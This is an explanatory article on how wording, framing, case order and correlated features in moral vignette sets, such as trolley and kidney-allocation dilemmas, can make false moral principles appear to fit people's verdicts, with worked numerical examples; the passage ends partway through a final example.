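# Surface confounds in moral vignette sets and the principles induced from them

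## Vignettes, verdicts and two principles that fit equally well

A moral vignette is a short description of a case on which someone gives a moral verdict, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "save group A". Philosophers argue from these cases, psychologists present them to large samples of people, and machine-learning researchers use the answers to predict or imitate human judgment. Researchers usually want to derive a general rule from the verdicts, such as "harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect", that also covers cases nobody has asked about. A rule derived this way is called an induced principle.

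An induced principle depends heavily on the vignette set, the collection of cases it was drawn from. Whoever wrote the cases chose each story's wording, length, order and incidental details. If one of these happens to correlate with the moral feature of interest, a rule based on it will fit the verdicts almost as well as a rule based on the moral feature, and the verdicts alone may not show which rule people were following.

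### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known vignettes derive from a case in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one man dies and five people live, yet most people accept the steering and are appalled by the framing.

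In the switch case, from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a passer-by replaces the driver and can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from the five and onto the one. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very fat man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to shove him into its path. Thomson had used a version of the footbridge case in a 1976 paper, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). Everybody Thomson asked rejected the shove, but larger samples are less unanimous. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley verdicts in Nicaragua, reports that in earlier research roughly four-fifths of participants approved of pulling the lever and only about half approved of pushing the man.

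One explanation for the difference is that the person who pushes uses the man as a means. Thomson proposed a test for this, devised for the case of a surgeon who cuts up one patient to save five. The agent uses the one only if the five could not have been saved had the one vanished just before the agent started. The passer-by therefore does not use the workman on the side track, since the passer-by could still save the five if he vanished. Pushing the fat man meets this condition, because without him nothing would stop the trolley.

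Thomson did not think this explained the verdicts. In her loop variant, the side track circles back towards the five, so that only the lone workman's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. Saving the five now depends on hitting the workman, yet Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Her own explanation was that shoving a man infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm, while turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

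Both explanations predict "permissible" for the switch and "wrong" for the footbridge, so the plain pair of cases can't distinguish between them. A cruder rule about touching the victim makes the same predictions. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) investigated contact as one of three candidate principles, along with the distinction between action and omission and the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. They wrote scenarios that vary one factor and hold the others constant. They called a factor a "principle" only if varying it in this way consistently shifted verdicts, which is a much stricter standard than fitting the verdicts on a pair.

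### From a verdict to a principle

Somebody writes the vignettes, and a researcher records people's verdicts on them. A learner then looks for a rule that reproduces those verdicts. The learner may be a person working by reflection alone. Cushman and Greene (2011) point out that many philosophers test their principles against intuitions about specific cases, and that ordinary people also construct explicit principles after the fact to match their intuitive responses.

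A statistical procedure may also induce the principles. The Moral Machine, an online game that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, shows players a driverless car about to crash and asks them to choose between two outcomes. The researchers used 39.61 million of these decisions, made in 233 countries and territories, to estimate how strongly each of nine factors, including age and the number of lives, shifts the choice.

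A preference model is a model fitted to choices in order to predict them, whether it is a simple regression or a neural network. A principle-extraction pipeline goes further and returns written principles, usually with the help of a language model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method.

Written principles are commonly scored on coverage and accuracy. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) define coverage as the share of cases on which a principle gives an answer, and accuracy as the share of those answers that match the recorded ones. They also stress that each record contains a choice but not the reason for it. In one comparison, they ran the same extraction method with two different language models on one set of conversations. One list of principles focused on understanding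 the user's concern and on relationships, the other on practical advice and on inviting the user to elaborate. A language model guided by the first list matched 65.7% of the choices in the test set, and one guided by the second matched 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it shows that such ties happen but not how often. The data were also preferences between chat replies, which are very different from verdicts on trolley problems.

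Asking people which principle they used does not seem to be a reliable way to identify it. When Cushman and colleagues asked for justifications, people generally cited action and physical contact but not the means principle. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser and colleagues (2007) found that most subjects could not give a justification that accounted for their own verdicts.

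### What counts as a confound

A confound is a feature that varies together with the feature under study, so we cannot tell from the verdicts which one matters. Foot described one in 1967, without using the term. In real life, the man on the tram track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and survive, whereas the judge's plan requires the innocent man to die. Aiming at a death therefore tends to go along with certainty that it will happen. Foot insisted that the question was whether aiming at a death matters in itself, apart from that certainty.

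Certainty of death could plainly be a moral reason, but many confounds are less plausible candidates. A surface feature is a property of how a case is presented or built that is provisionally assumed not to be a moral reason. One practical test is whether a writer can change the feature without changing the facts of the story. For example, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) instructs a language model to add a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, without altering any event, action or outcome. An artifact is a pattern that a surface feature leaves in the verdicts or in the fitted model.

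Surface confounds come in four kinds.

*Wording* covers vocabulary, grammar, length and the form of the question. The switch vignettes in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* are about a man called John, and participants answer yes or no to whether it is "morally acceptable" for him to throw the switch. The footbridge vignette in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* begins "You are on a footbridge" and ends with "What should you do?", which participants answer on a scale from 1 to 6. Pooling the first study's switch cases with the second study's footbridge case would produce a set in which grammatical person, question and answer scale all change along with whether a victim is used as a means.

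*Framing* concerns what the description emphasizes. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 widely used dilemmas. They discuss earlier work which found that people lean towards inaction when a dilemma mentions killing and towards action when it mentions saving. They removed both words from the final question in every dilemma but kept them in the description of the proposed action. Framing is hard to separate from wording, since a single verb can change the emphasis.

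*Order* becomes a confound when a scenario's position in the sequence is correlated with its content, for example when every participant sees the footbridge case before the switch case. Cushman and colleagues prevented this by counterbalancing. They gave each participant 32 scenarios in two blocks of 16 and varied the order across participants, both within and between blocks.

*Correlated scenario features* are part of the story itself. In the older "personal" version of a dilemma about a nuclear reactor, the protagonist is inspecting a plant that may have failed its safety requirements, and can stop a disaster only by pushing the plant's foreman into the fuel rods. Christensen and colleagues objected that readers may find it easier to sacrifice a man who looks responsible for the danger than a random innocent person, so they removed the information about the plant's safety record. A feature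 like this is harder to classify than a verb or a pronoun, because blame is often a good moral reason. It is a surface feature only when the researcher is studying something else, in this case the effect of direct physical involvement.

### One hundred vignettes

Suppose a set contains 100 vignettes, 50 of which involve harm used as a means. The author wrote 48 of those 50 in the second person ("you are standing on a footbridge"), but only 2 of the other 50. People answer "wrong" in 90% of the means cases and in 10% of the rest. Suppose also, for now, that grammatical person doesn't affect their answers.

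The two candidate principles are "harm as a means is wrong" and "second-person cases are wrong". Each implies "not wrong" when its condition fails, so both cover every case. The table shows how many verdicts each principle matches, on average, for a respondent who answers the whole set.

| Type of vignette | Number | "Wrong" verdicts | Matches, means rule | Matches, second-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
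| Means, second person | 48 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Means, third person | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Not means, second person | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Not means, third person | 48 | 4.8 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 90 | 86.8 |

The means rule, a real moral principle, is 90% accurate. The second-person rule is about pronouns, and nobody would defend it as ethics, but it is 86.8% accurate, 3.2 percentage points lower.

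If the two features are crossed evenly, with 25 vignettes of each of the four types, and people judge as before, the means rule still scores 90%. The second-person rule matches 22.5 verdicts in each of the two types where it agrees with the means rule and 2.5 in each of the two where it disagrees, for a total of 50 out of 100, which is no better than chance.

The better score on the original set did not establish which principle was right. A different population might react only to grammatical person and ignore means. If these people answer "wrong" to about 93.5% of second-person cases and 6.5% of third-person cases, the original set again yields "wrong" in 90% of the means cases and 10% of the rest. The means rule therefore scores 90% again, although nobody in this population uses it.

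The rival rule's score does differ, rising from 86.8% to about 93.5%, so a researcher who thought to test the second-person rule would have a clue. But the two rules give the same answer on 96 of the 100 vignettes, so the whole difference between their scores comes from the other four. Each of those four has its own plot and oddities, and a strange detail in one or two could reverse the ranking. Surveying more respondents would measure the verdicts on these four vignettes more precisely, but the comparison would still depend on only four cases.

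Holding back some vignettes for testing, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help much either, because the held-back cases come from the same lopsided set. If a researcher draws 20 of the 100 at random, there is about a 40% chance that none of the four informative vignettes is among them. The two rules then give identical answers on the entire test and get the same score. On the evenly crossed set, the rules disagree on 50 vignettes and the two populations look very different, with the means rule scoring 90% for the first and 50% for the second.

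### Changed verdicts and misled learners

In the first population, the pronoun did not affect anyone's judgment. The verdicts accurately record what people think about harm as a means, and a learner errs only if it bases its principle on the pronoun. New cases in which the two features no longer occur together expose the error.

In the second population, the pronoun changed the verdicts. A learner that returns "second-person cases are wrong" has correctly described what influenced people's verdicts, while a researcher who reports "harm as a means is wrong" has a false principle. Crossing the features measures the pronoun's effect but does not remove it from the verdicts, so someone still has to decide what to do with a moral judgment that depends on grammar.

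Real populations may well be mixtures, and the same surface feature can do both kinds of damage in one set. "Kill" and "save" can shift the answers and also correlate with a particular type of case. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that wording could change verdicts when people are asked to endorse principles for AI systems. It treats "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, yet they may draw different levels of agreement. If answers depend that much on how the question is asked, different procedures would produce different sets of principles, and each set could be a faithful summary of the answers behind it. The paper gives no measurement of this effect, but it is easy to test by giving both versions to comparable groups of people and comparing the answers.

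## How wording and framing move people's verdicts

If comparable groups read differently worded versions of one case, and the versions describe the same events, any difference between the groups' verdicts must come from wording or chance. Confirming that the versions describe the same events is often hard, because changing a word can also change what readers believe about the case.

### "Kill" and "save"

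Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, presented the switch case and asked people how far they agreed with throwing the switch and with doing nothing. The scale ran from −5 to +5, with no zero for a neutral answer. Half of the participants read a "kill" version, which said that one person would die if they threw the switch and five would die if they did nothing. The other half read a "save" version, which said that throwing the switch would save the five and doing nothing would save the one. Average agreement with throwing the switch was −0.78 in the "kill" version and +0.65 in the "save" version, a difference of 1.43 points that took the average from slight disagreement to slight agreement.

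The two versions draw attention to different people, so the emotional tone of the verb may not be the only cause of this effect. The option of throwing the switch mentions only the one victim in the "kill" version and only the five survivors in the "save" version. Petrinovich and O'Neill also cautioned that the wording and order effects in their research were not always large and did not always appear.

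A similar change of description had a much bigger effect in a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the alternative has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% of respondents favoured the certain programme. Only 22% favoured it when it was described as a programme under which 400 people would die.

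*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles on this kind of positive and negative description, with 49,564 participants. It measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the average was *d* = 0.50, conventionally considered a medium effect. But small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and results clustered suspiciously at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding 93 hypothetical missing results to correct for this reduced the average to *d* = 0.22.

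We can't learn much about trolley cases from either number. McDonald and colleagues compared 243 effect sizes by type of scenario. Of these, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants, leaving 36 for everything else. The original problem produced a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than all the other scenarios together (0.46). So the meta-analysis is good evidence that such effects exist, but weak evidence of how large they are in any particular vignette set.

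### Outcomes that "will" happen

Vignettes normally stipulate that the five will die or that the one will be killed, but readers don't necessarily accept this. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 84 people 18 sacrificial dilemmas that all used "will" and asked how likely each outcome was. Only 13.6% of the answers gave the five a 100% chance of surviving if the one was sacrificed. The average estimate of that chance was 83.6% in the switch case and 68.5% in the footbridge case, so people were less confident that the shove would work.

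People who thought the sacrifice more likely to save the five were more likely to prefer it, whether or not the dilemma involved direct physical harm. Comparing the switch with the footbridge therefore also compares a plan that readers mostly believe will work with one they find rather doubtful, even though the stipulated outcomes are identical.

Shou and colleagues then varied the phrasing. In one version, 138 people read that the individual "will die" and the five workers "will survive". In the other, 134 people read that each outcome had a "100% chance". Preference for the sacrifice was higher with "100%" in all seven dilemmas for which the paper lists percentages, by about 9 percentage points on average. It rose from 78.3% to 82.1% in the switch case, from 35.5% to 43.3% in the footbridge case, and from 52.9% to 67.2% in the "burning" case. Their regression model gives 4.3 times greater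 odds of choosing the sacrifice with "100%", but the raw percentages correspond to odds ratios between 1.3 and 2.3, which seem a safer guide to the size of the effect.

In an earlier experiment by Kortenkamp and Moore, replacing "will" with "might" made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice. This is unsurprising, since a plan that might fail is a worse reason to kill someone. "Will" and "100%" are supposed to be equivalent, but if readers take "will" to mean "probably", they are responding sensibly to a difference in the facts as they understand them, and researchers are wrong to assume that everyone judged the same facts.

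### "You" and "John"

Nadelhoffer and Feltz gave the switch case to undergraduates at Florida State University (Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2013). Of the 43 students who read a version about "you", 65% called throwing the switch permissible, compared with 90% of the 42 who read about "John". The gap is 25 points, but because the groups were small, the data are compatible with anything from about 8 to 42 points.

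The direction of a framing effect can also differ between groups of people. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich used a story in which either "you" or "Jim" can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. In the results collected in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014), 19% of non-philosophers thought that "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% thought that "Jim" was. Among philosophers, the numbers were 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". If researchers had pooled equal numbers of both groups, they would have found 27.5% and 31%, and might well have concluded that the pronoun makes no difference.

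Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophical training didn't seem to reduce framing or order effects in the types of scenario they tested, even among people with expertise on the issues in question.

Demaree-Cotton doubts that the pronoun is morally irrelevant. Readers know a lot about their own motives, feelings and abilities, and nothing about Jim's, so changing the agent may change the case. One result from Nadelhoffer and Feltz fits this suggestion. They also asked how much control the agent had over the outcome, and readers gave John more control than "you", with average ratings of 5.12 and 4.28 out of 7 (reported in Andow 2016, *Reliable but not home free?*), although the physical situation was the same. This doesn't show that the difference in perceived control caused the difference in verdicts, but it suggests that changing the pronoun also changes how readers understand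 the situation.

### What the question asks

Researchers ask whether an act is permissible, appropriate, or wrong, or ask what one should do, and often compare the answers across studies. *It's not right but it's permitted* notes a common assumption in the field that such terms are interchangeable. Earlier research on that assumption had given mixed results.

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested four adjectives on 15 vignettes. Participants were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The words differ in meaning, which probably explains part of this result. "Forbidden" suggests that somebody has made a rule, and people can think an act is wrong without blaming the person who did it.

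Shou and colleagues asked which option was "morally better" because they were concerned that "permissible" brings in legal and conventional considerations, and that asking what "should" be done may lead to harsher judgments.

Verdicts can change greatly when the question changes from what someone may do to what they must do. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello that Demaree-Cotton includes, 94% of the people who saw the switch case first thought it acceptable to turn the trolley, but only 34% thought it obligatory. In the same group, 46% thought it acceptable to push the man off the footbridge. If a researcher merged a data set that asked whether turning the trolley is obligatory with one that asked whether pushing the man is acceptable, and counted a yes to either question as approval, the switch would get 34% approval and the footbridge 46%. This would reverse the best-known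 contrast in the literature, even though every participant had answered sensibly.

### How often framing changes a verdict

Philosophers have mostly discussed these effects as a threat to moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs that people don't infer from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make intuitions unreliable, so nobody is justified in holding one without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that Sinnott-Armstrong had shown that framing has effects, but not how likely it is to determine what a given person believes.

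If 90% of people call an act right under one framing and 20% do under another, Demaree-Cotton takes the 70-point difference as the chance that a randomly chosen person would have given the opposite verdict under the other framing. Across thirty effects from the published studies, this chance averages about 20%, so roughly 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45% probability of error as a clear example of too high a risk. Demaree-Cotton thinks 20% is probably low enough for a belief to start out justified, and she puts the burden of showing otherwise on him. She also expects framing to affect everyday judgments less, since the experiments use strange dilemmas on which few people hold firm views.

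The 80% figure mainly reflects order effects, however. Only four of the thirty effects come from wording, and all four compare "you" with a named character. Their average chance of changing a verdict is 28%, and Demaree-Cotton suspects that they aren't genuine framing effects. She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's study because they asked people to choose or to say what they would do, rather than to evaluate an act morally. That rule is defensible, but it means her average doesn't cover the effect of saying "kill" rather than "save".

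McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to treating the difference between two groups as the probability that framing determined a randomly selected person's judgment. Suppose 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other. Perhaps only 20% of people would change their verdict. But everyone might change, with 60% moving from approval to disapproval and 40% moving the other way. The 20-point difference is only the minimum share of people who would change. Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, which is risky because philosophers and non-philosophers shifted in opposite directions. However, her average leaves out comparisons that showed no significant effect, and including them would have made verdicts look more stable.

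Researchers can also test for framing effects by showing both versions of a vignette to the same people instead of comparing separate groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They describe all earlier work as comparing separate groups, but McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with data from people who had seen both versions. A weakness of this design is that people who notice the repetition may give consistent answers just to be consistent.

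Andow adds that consistent verdicts aren't necessarily reliable, because someone can give the same wrong answer under every wording. This seems clearly right, and it means that no framing experiment could show on its own that intuitions are reliable.

Someone inducing principles can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Even if Demaree-Cotton is right that four in five verdicts would survive a change of framing, shifts in the remaining fifth can produce a false principle if the wording correlates with the type of case.

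### From a wording effect to a false principle

Suppose that in each of 40 vignettes, one person dies so that five can live. In 20 of them the agent pushes someone, and in the other 20 the agent diverts a threat. Suppose also that people draw no distinction between pushing and diverting, that 55% would approve in every case if the wording were neutral, and that the word "kill" lowers approval by 10 points and "save" raises it by 10.

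If the author uses "kill" in all the pushing cases and "save" in all the diverting cases, approval will be 45% for pushing and 65% for diverting. This could easily happen by accident, since "kill" comes naturally when describing a shove and "save" when describing a switch. The majority verdict will then be "wrong" in all 20 pushing cases and "permissible" in all 20 diverting cases. The principle "pushing is wrong and diverting is permissible" will have perfect coverage and accuracy, even though nobody in this population distinguishes between pushing and diverting.

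As with the pronouns in the set of 100 vignettes, adding participants would not separate the effect of the word "kill" from that of the type of act. Using "kill" equally often in pushing and diverting cases would separate them, and approval would then average 55% for both. Partly balancing the word shrinks the error in proportion. With "kill" in 16 of the pushing cases and 4 of the diverting cases, approval averages 49% and 61%, so 12 points of the 20-point gap remain.

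Efforts to neutralize wording can also be uneven. Shou and colleagues tried to avoid loaded words, as Christensen and colleagues had. For example, they worded one option as "comply with the tribal leader's request". Where neutral wording was difficult, they sometimes restated the benefit, as in "throw the injured person overboard to stop the boat from sinking". As a result, only some options remind the reader of the good outcome. Anyone comparing types of case in such a set should check that the reminders aren't concentrated in one type.

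Wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference between pushing and switching. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which people were reluctant to kill at close quarters however the researchers presented the problem. The odds of sacrificing one person to save five were five times greater when no pushing was involved. Shou and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the effect of "100%" depended on whether a dilemma involved direct physical harm. A fivefold difference in odds would survive a good deal of careless wording, though its measured size could be wrong. Careless wording is a much greater threat to findings about finer distinctions.

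### Why small effects matter in close cases

McDonald and colleagues' corrected average of *d* = 0.22 is too small to matter in many cases, but not all. To see where it matters, suppose that people's attitudes towards an act are normally distributed and that people approve of the act when their attitude passes a threshold. A less favourable wording then lowers everyone's attitude by the same amount.

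| Approval under the favourable wording | Approval after a shift of *d* = 0.22 | Approval after a shift of *d* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.3% | 87.4% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
| 55% | 46.2% | 35.4% |

Near-unanimous cases hardly move. In the evenly divided case the same shift costs about 9 percentage points and reverses the majority.

Close cases are often the ones that decide between principles. Almost any seriously proposed rule forbids gratuitous murder, so verdicts on murder can't separate the candidates. Thomson's loop case can, because the rule against using someone as a means forbids turning the trolley there, while Thomson's own account allows it. If 55% of people approved of turning it, a researcher who records majority verdicts would enter "permissible" and count the case as support for Thomson's account. A slightly grimmer description could lower approval to 46%, and the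 same case would then count as support for the rule against using someone as a means.

Recording the full range of answers instead of the majority prevents this sudden reversal, but the shift remains in the data. Andow makes a similar point about philosophers, who weigh the strength of intuitions as well as their direction. In one of his examples, John and Jane both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, so they would probably design quite different benefits systems. A wording that weakened one of these intuitions without reversing it could likewise change a theory, and a yes-or-no survey would not detect the weakening.

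## How the order of cases and options moves verdicts

Two people can read the same vignette and give different verdicts because one of them has just judged another case. Order matters inside a vignette too. A writer asking about two patients and one kidney has to put one of the options, the patients, on the left and list each patient's features, such as age, habits and dependents, in some sequence. Any of these orders can become a confound, but the evidence is much better for the order of cases than for the order of options or features.

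### The footbridge before the switch

In the paper that compared "kill" with "save", Petrinovich and O'Neill also gave people series of dilemmas in different orders. One group started with the dilemma where the researchers expected the most agreement with acting and ended with the one where they expected the least. Another group saw the reverse order. Order affected the answers when every dilemma was a trolley case, but had no major effect in two series with more varied dilemmas.

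Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed these results one dilemma at a time and also found effects in the varied series. In one of them, 59 people judged the switch case and two medical cases in which saving five patients results in a healthy person's death. Average agreement with throwing the switch, on the scale from −5 to +5, was 2.9 when the switch case came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In the all-trolley series, order changed the ratings of the switch case but not of the footbridge case. However, order significantly changed the ratings of only four of the eleven dilemmas across the three series. The medical series result has a *p*-value of about 0.04, which could easily arise by chance among eleven comparisons.

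Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello's experiment shows the same pattern more clearly. Among people who saw the switch case first, 94% approved of turning the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had just judged the footbridge case. Approval of pushing the man differed by just 2 points between the two orders.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people in Göttingen. In each of five versions, a railway employee called Karl can save three workers only by doing something that kills one stranger. The versions ranged from pushing the stranger off a bridge to throwing a switch, and neighbouring versions differed as little as possible. Half of the participants judged them in order from the push to the switch, and the other half in reverse. For comparison, another 100 students judged a single version each. The table shows the percentage who disagreed with acting, using the researchers'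 names for the three intermediate cases.

| Case | Alone (20 people per case) | Switch first (25 people) | Push first (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

About two-thirds of participants approved of throwing the switch when that case came first, and about two-thirds disapproved when it came last. The switch's average rating on a six-point scale fell from 4.08 to 2.68, a *d* of about 0.95, which is nearly twice the uncorrected average for framing effects in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis. The push averaged 2.16 in both orders, although with groups this small the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 0.7 points.

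Individual answers show how this happened. In the push-first group, twenty people began by rejecting the push, and only three of them later moved to approval. In the other group, seventeen began by approving of the switch, and eleven of them had changed to disapproval by the time they reached the push.

Wiegmann and colleagues think the effect was unusually large because each case closely resembled the one before it, so participants never reached an obvious point at which to change their answer. They did not vary the similarity, so this remains a guess. If they are right, vignette sets that change one feature at a time, the standard way to isolate a feature, may be prone to the same effect.

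### Why the footbridge case has more influence

Fatigue doesn't easily explain the asymmetry, because the push got the same rating whether it came first or last. The push's low rating doesn't explain why it didn't change either, because it had plenty of room to rise when the push followed the switch.

Petrinovich and O'Neill suggested that the strength of people's first answer influences the strength of their later ones. Wiegmann and colleagues object that strong approval should then carry over as well as strong disapproval. But people who judged one case alone disapproved of the push more strongly than they approved of the switch, rating the push 1.55 points below the middle of the scale and the switch only 0.95 above it. Strength alone would therefore predict some asymmetry, but not that judging the switch first has no effect at all.

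Another possibility is that people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Someone who sees the push first and rejects it may think "you must not kill an innocent person" and then notice that the same rule forbids throwing the switch. Someone who sees the switch first and approves doesn't need to formulate a rule, so they have none to apply to the push.

Lanteri and colleagues preferred an explanation based on emotion. On their account, pushing a man triggers a strong, stable feeling that also affects later reasoning, while calmer reasoning about the switch can't change how people feel about the push. Both explanations could be true, and Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that a principle may carry over only if a matching emotion supports it. Their experiment recorded only ratings, so it can't settle the matter.

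### Order and the choice between principles

Thomson used the loop case against the means principle, but Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that intuitions about this case also depend on context. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* reports that people rate turning the trolley as less permissible after a case like the footbridge than after the switch. Liao and colleagues conclude that this undermines the use of the loop case as evidence. It seems safer to conclude only that the case is poor evidence when researchers present it in a single order, since a verdict that held in both orders would still be some evidence.

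Philosophical training did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, which compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a switch case and one other case, in random order. In the other case, the agent either pushed a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or dropped someone in front of it through a trapdoor. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about different versions of the case. The delay did not reduce the order effects, and neither did having a stable prior opinion.

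In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people about abstract principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. People who saw the footbridge case before the switch case were more likely to judge the two alike, and someone who judges them alike has less reason to accept a principle that separates them. The order of the cases affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine.

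If this is right, order can mislead researchers both through people's verdicts and through the principles people say they hold. But the results were mixed. Order affected philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills is more blameworthy than one who gets home safely) but not of a principle about action and omission. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern on all three principles. The order of the moral luck cases also affected philosophers' views on double effect, which nobody had predicted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman called the evidence tentative, and some of these effects may well be chance.

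### Thirteen crashes in a row

A Moral Machine session contains 13 crashes, so carry-over could be a serious problem. Awad and colleagues varied the order of the crashes between sessions, placed the two outcomes on the left and right at random, and inserted a short animation after each choice to clear the player's mind.

They measured the influence of each factor by its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that players spare a group when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes as the design distributes them. For age it is 0.49, so a young group's probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an elderly group's. This method assumes that players' choices did not depend on the cases they had already seen or on which side each outcome appeared.

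To check the assumption about earlier crashes, Awad and colleagues re-estimated all nine AMCEs separately at each of the 13 positions. The estimates were very similar, and no effect changed direction. This is good evidence that preferences don't drift much during a session, but weaker evidence that particular cases don't affect later answers. The crashes before position seven, for example, are a random mixture, so one type could push the answers up and another down without changing the average. Comparing answers given immediately after different types of crash would be a more direct test.

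The researchers also estimated the AMCEs separately for options on the left and on the right, and again found little difference. But these two estimates have to agree, apart from small differences due to weighting, even if order affects choices. This is because the two levels of an attribute always compete with each other in the main analysis, so sparing one group means sacrificing the other. Suppose players spare the young group 80% of the time when it is on the left but only 70% when it is on the right, which is a clear order effect. They then spare the elderly group 30% of the time on the left and 20% on the right. The AMCE is 80 − 30 = 50 points for left-hand options and 70 − 20 = 50 points for right-hand options.

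The overall AMCEs are probably still unaffected by this problem, because random placement puts each group on each side equally often. In the example, players spare the young group 75% of the time overall and the elderly group 25%, which again gives a difference of 50 points. Language models can be far more sensitive to the order of options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the order changed the ranking of moral principles, or how the ranking broke down, in 26 of 30 sets.

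The Moral Machine may also be less prone to carry-over than a trolley battery. Seeing the footbridge case makes people more reluctant to act in later cases, but Moral Machine players choose which of two groups a car will kill. The AMCE for inaction over action is only 0.06, so players seem to pay little attention to the difference between acting and not acting, which is what carry-over would affect.

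### The same kidney patients, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers randomized which patient appeared on the left and the order in which the features were listed.

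When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people made the same choice about 99% of the time or more. On controversial pairs, they went against their own more common choice around 10–18% of the time, according to the paper's summary. The averages for individual controversial pairs range from 10.3% to 14.2%. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would score only about 41% on this measure, so these rates are larger than they look. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs.

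We can't treat these percentages as order effects. The layout and the day both changed between sessions, so a different answer might come from the patient's position, the order of the features, a passing mood, a change of mind or a careless click. The larger study also repeated pairs within a session, which leaves much less time between repeats but still changes sides and features together, so the study gives no separate estimate for the order of features. Isolating order would require repeating some pairs in an unchanged layout for comparison. Wiegmann and colleagues mention earlier research on legal decisions and on children's moral reasoning in which the influence of information depended on whether it came early or late, so an order effect on kidney decisions would not be surprising.

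People were least consistent when the two patients had similar claims, as measured by the weights that a statistical model inferred from each person's answers. The answers to these close cases, which a learner needs most, were therefore the least reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, since even models trained on the choices of a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%. The models used to compare different people also had more data, because they were trained on all of each person's sessions. People may therefore agree with themselves rather more than the 6.2-point gap suggests,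 but a single session is still weak evidence of which principle somebody holds.

### From a fixed order to a false principle

Suppose every participant judges ten cases about trains, then the footbridge case, then ten cases about boats. In each train and boat case, the agent diverts a danger from five people towards one, and 60% of people would approve if they judged only that case. Suppose also that the footbridge case lowers approval of every later case by 16 points, the drop that Lanteri and colleagues found for the switch case.

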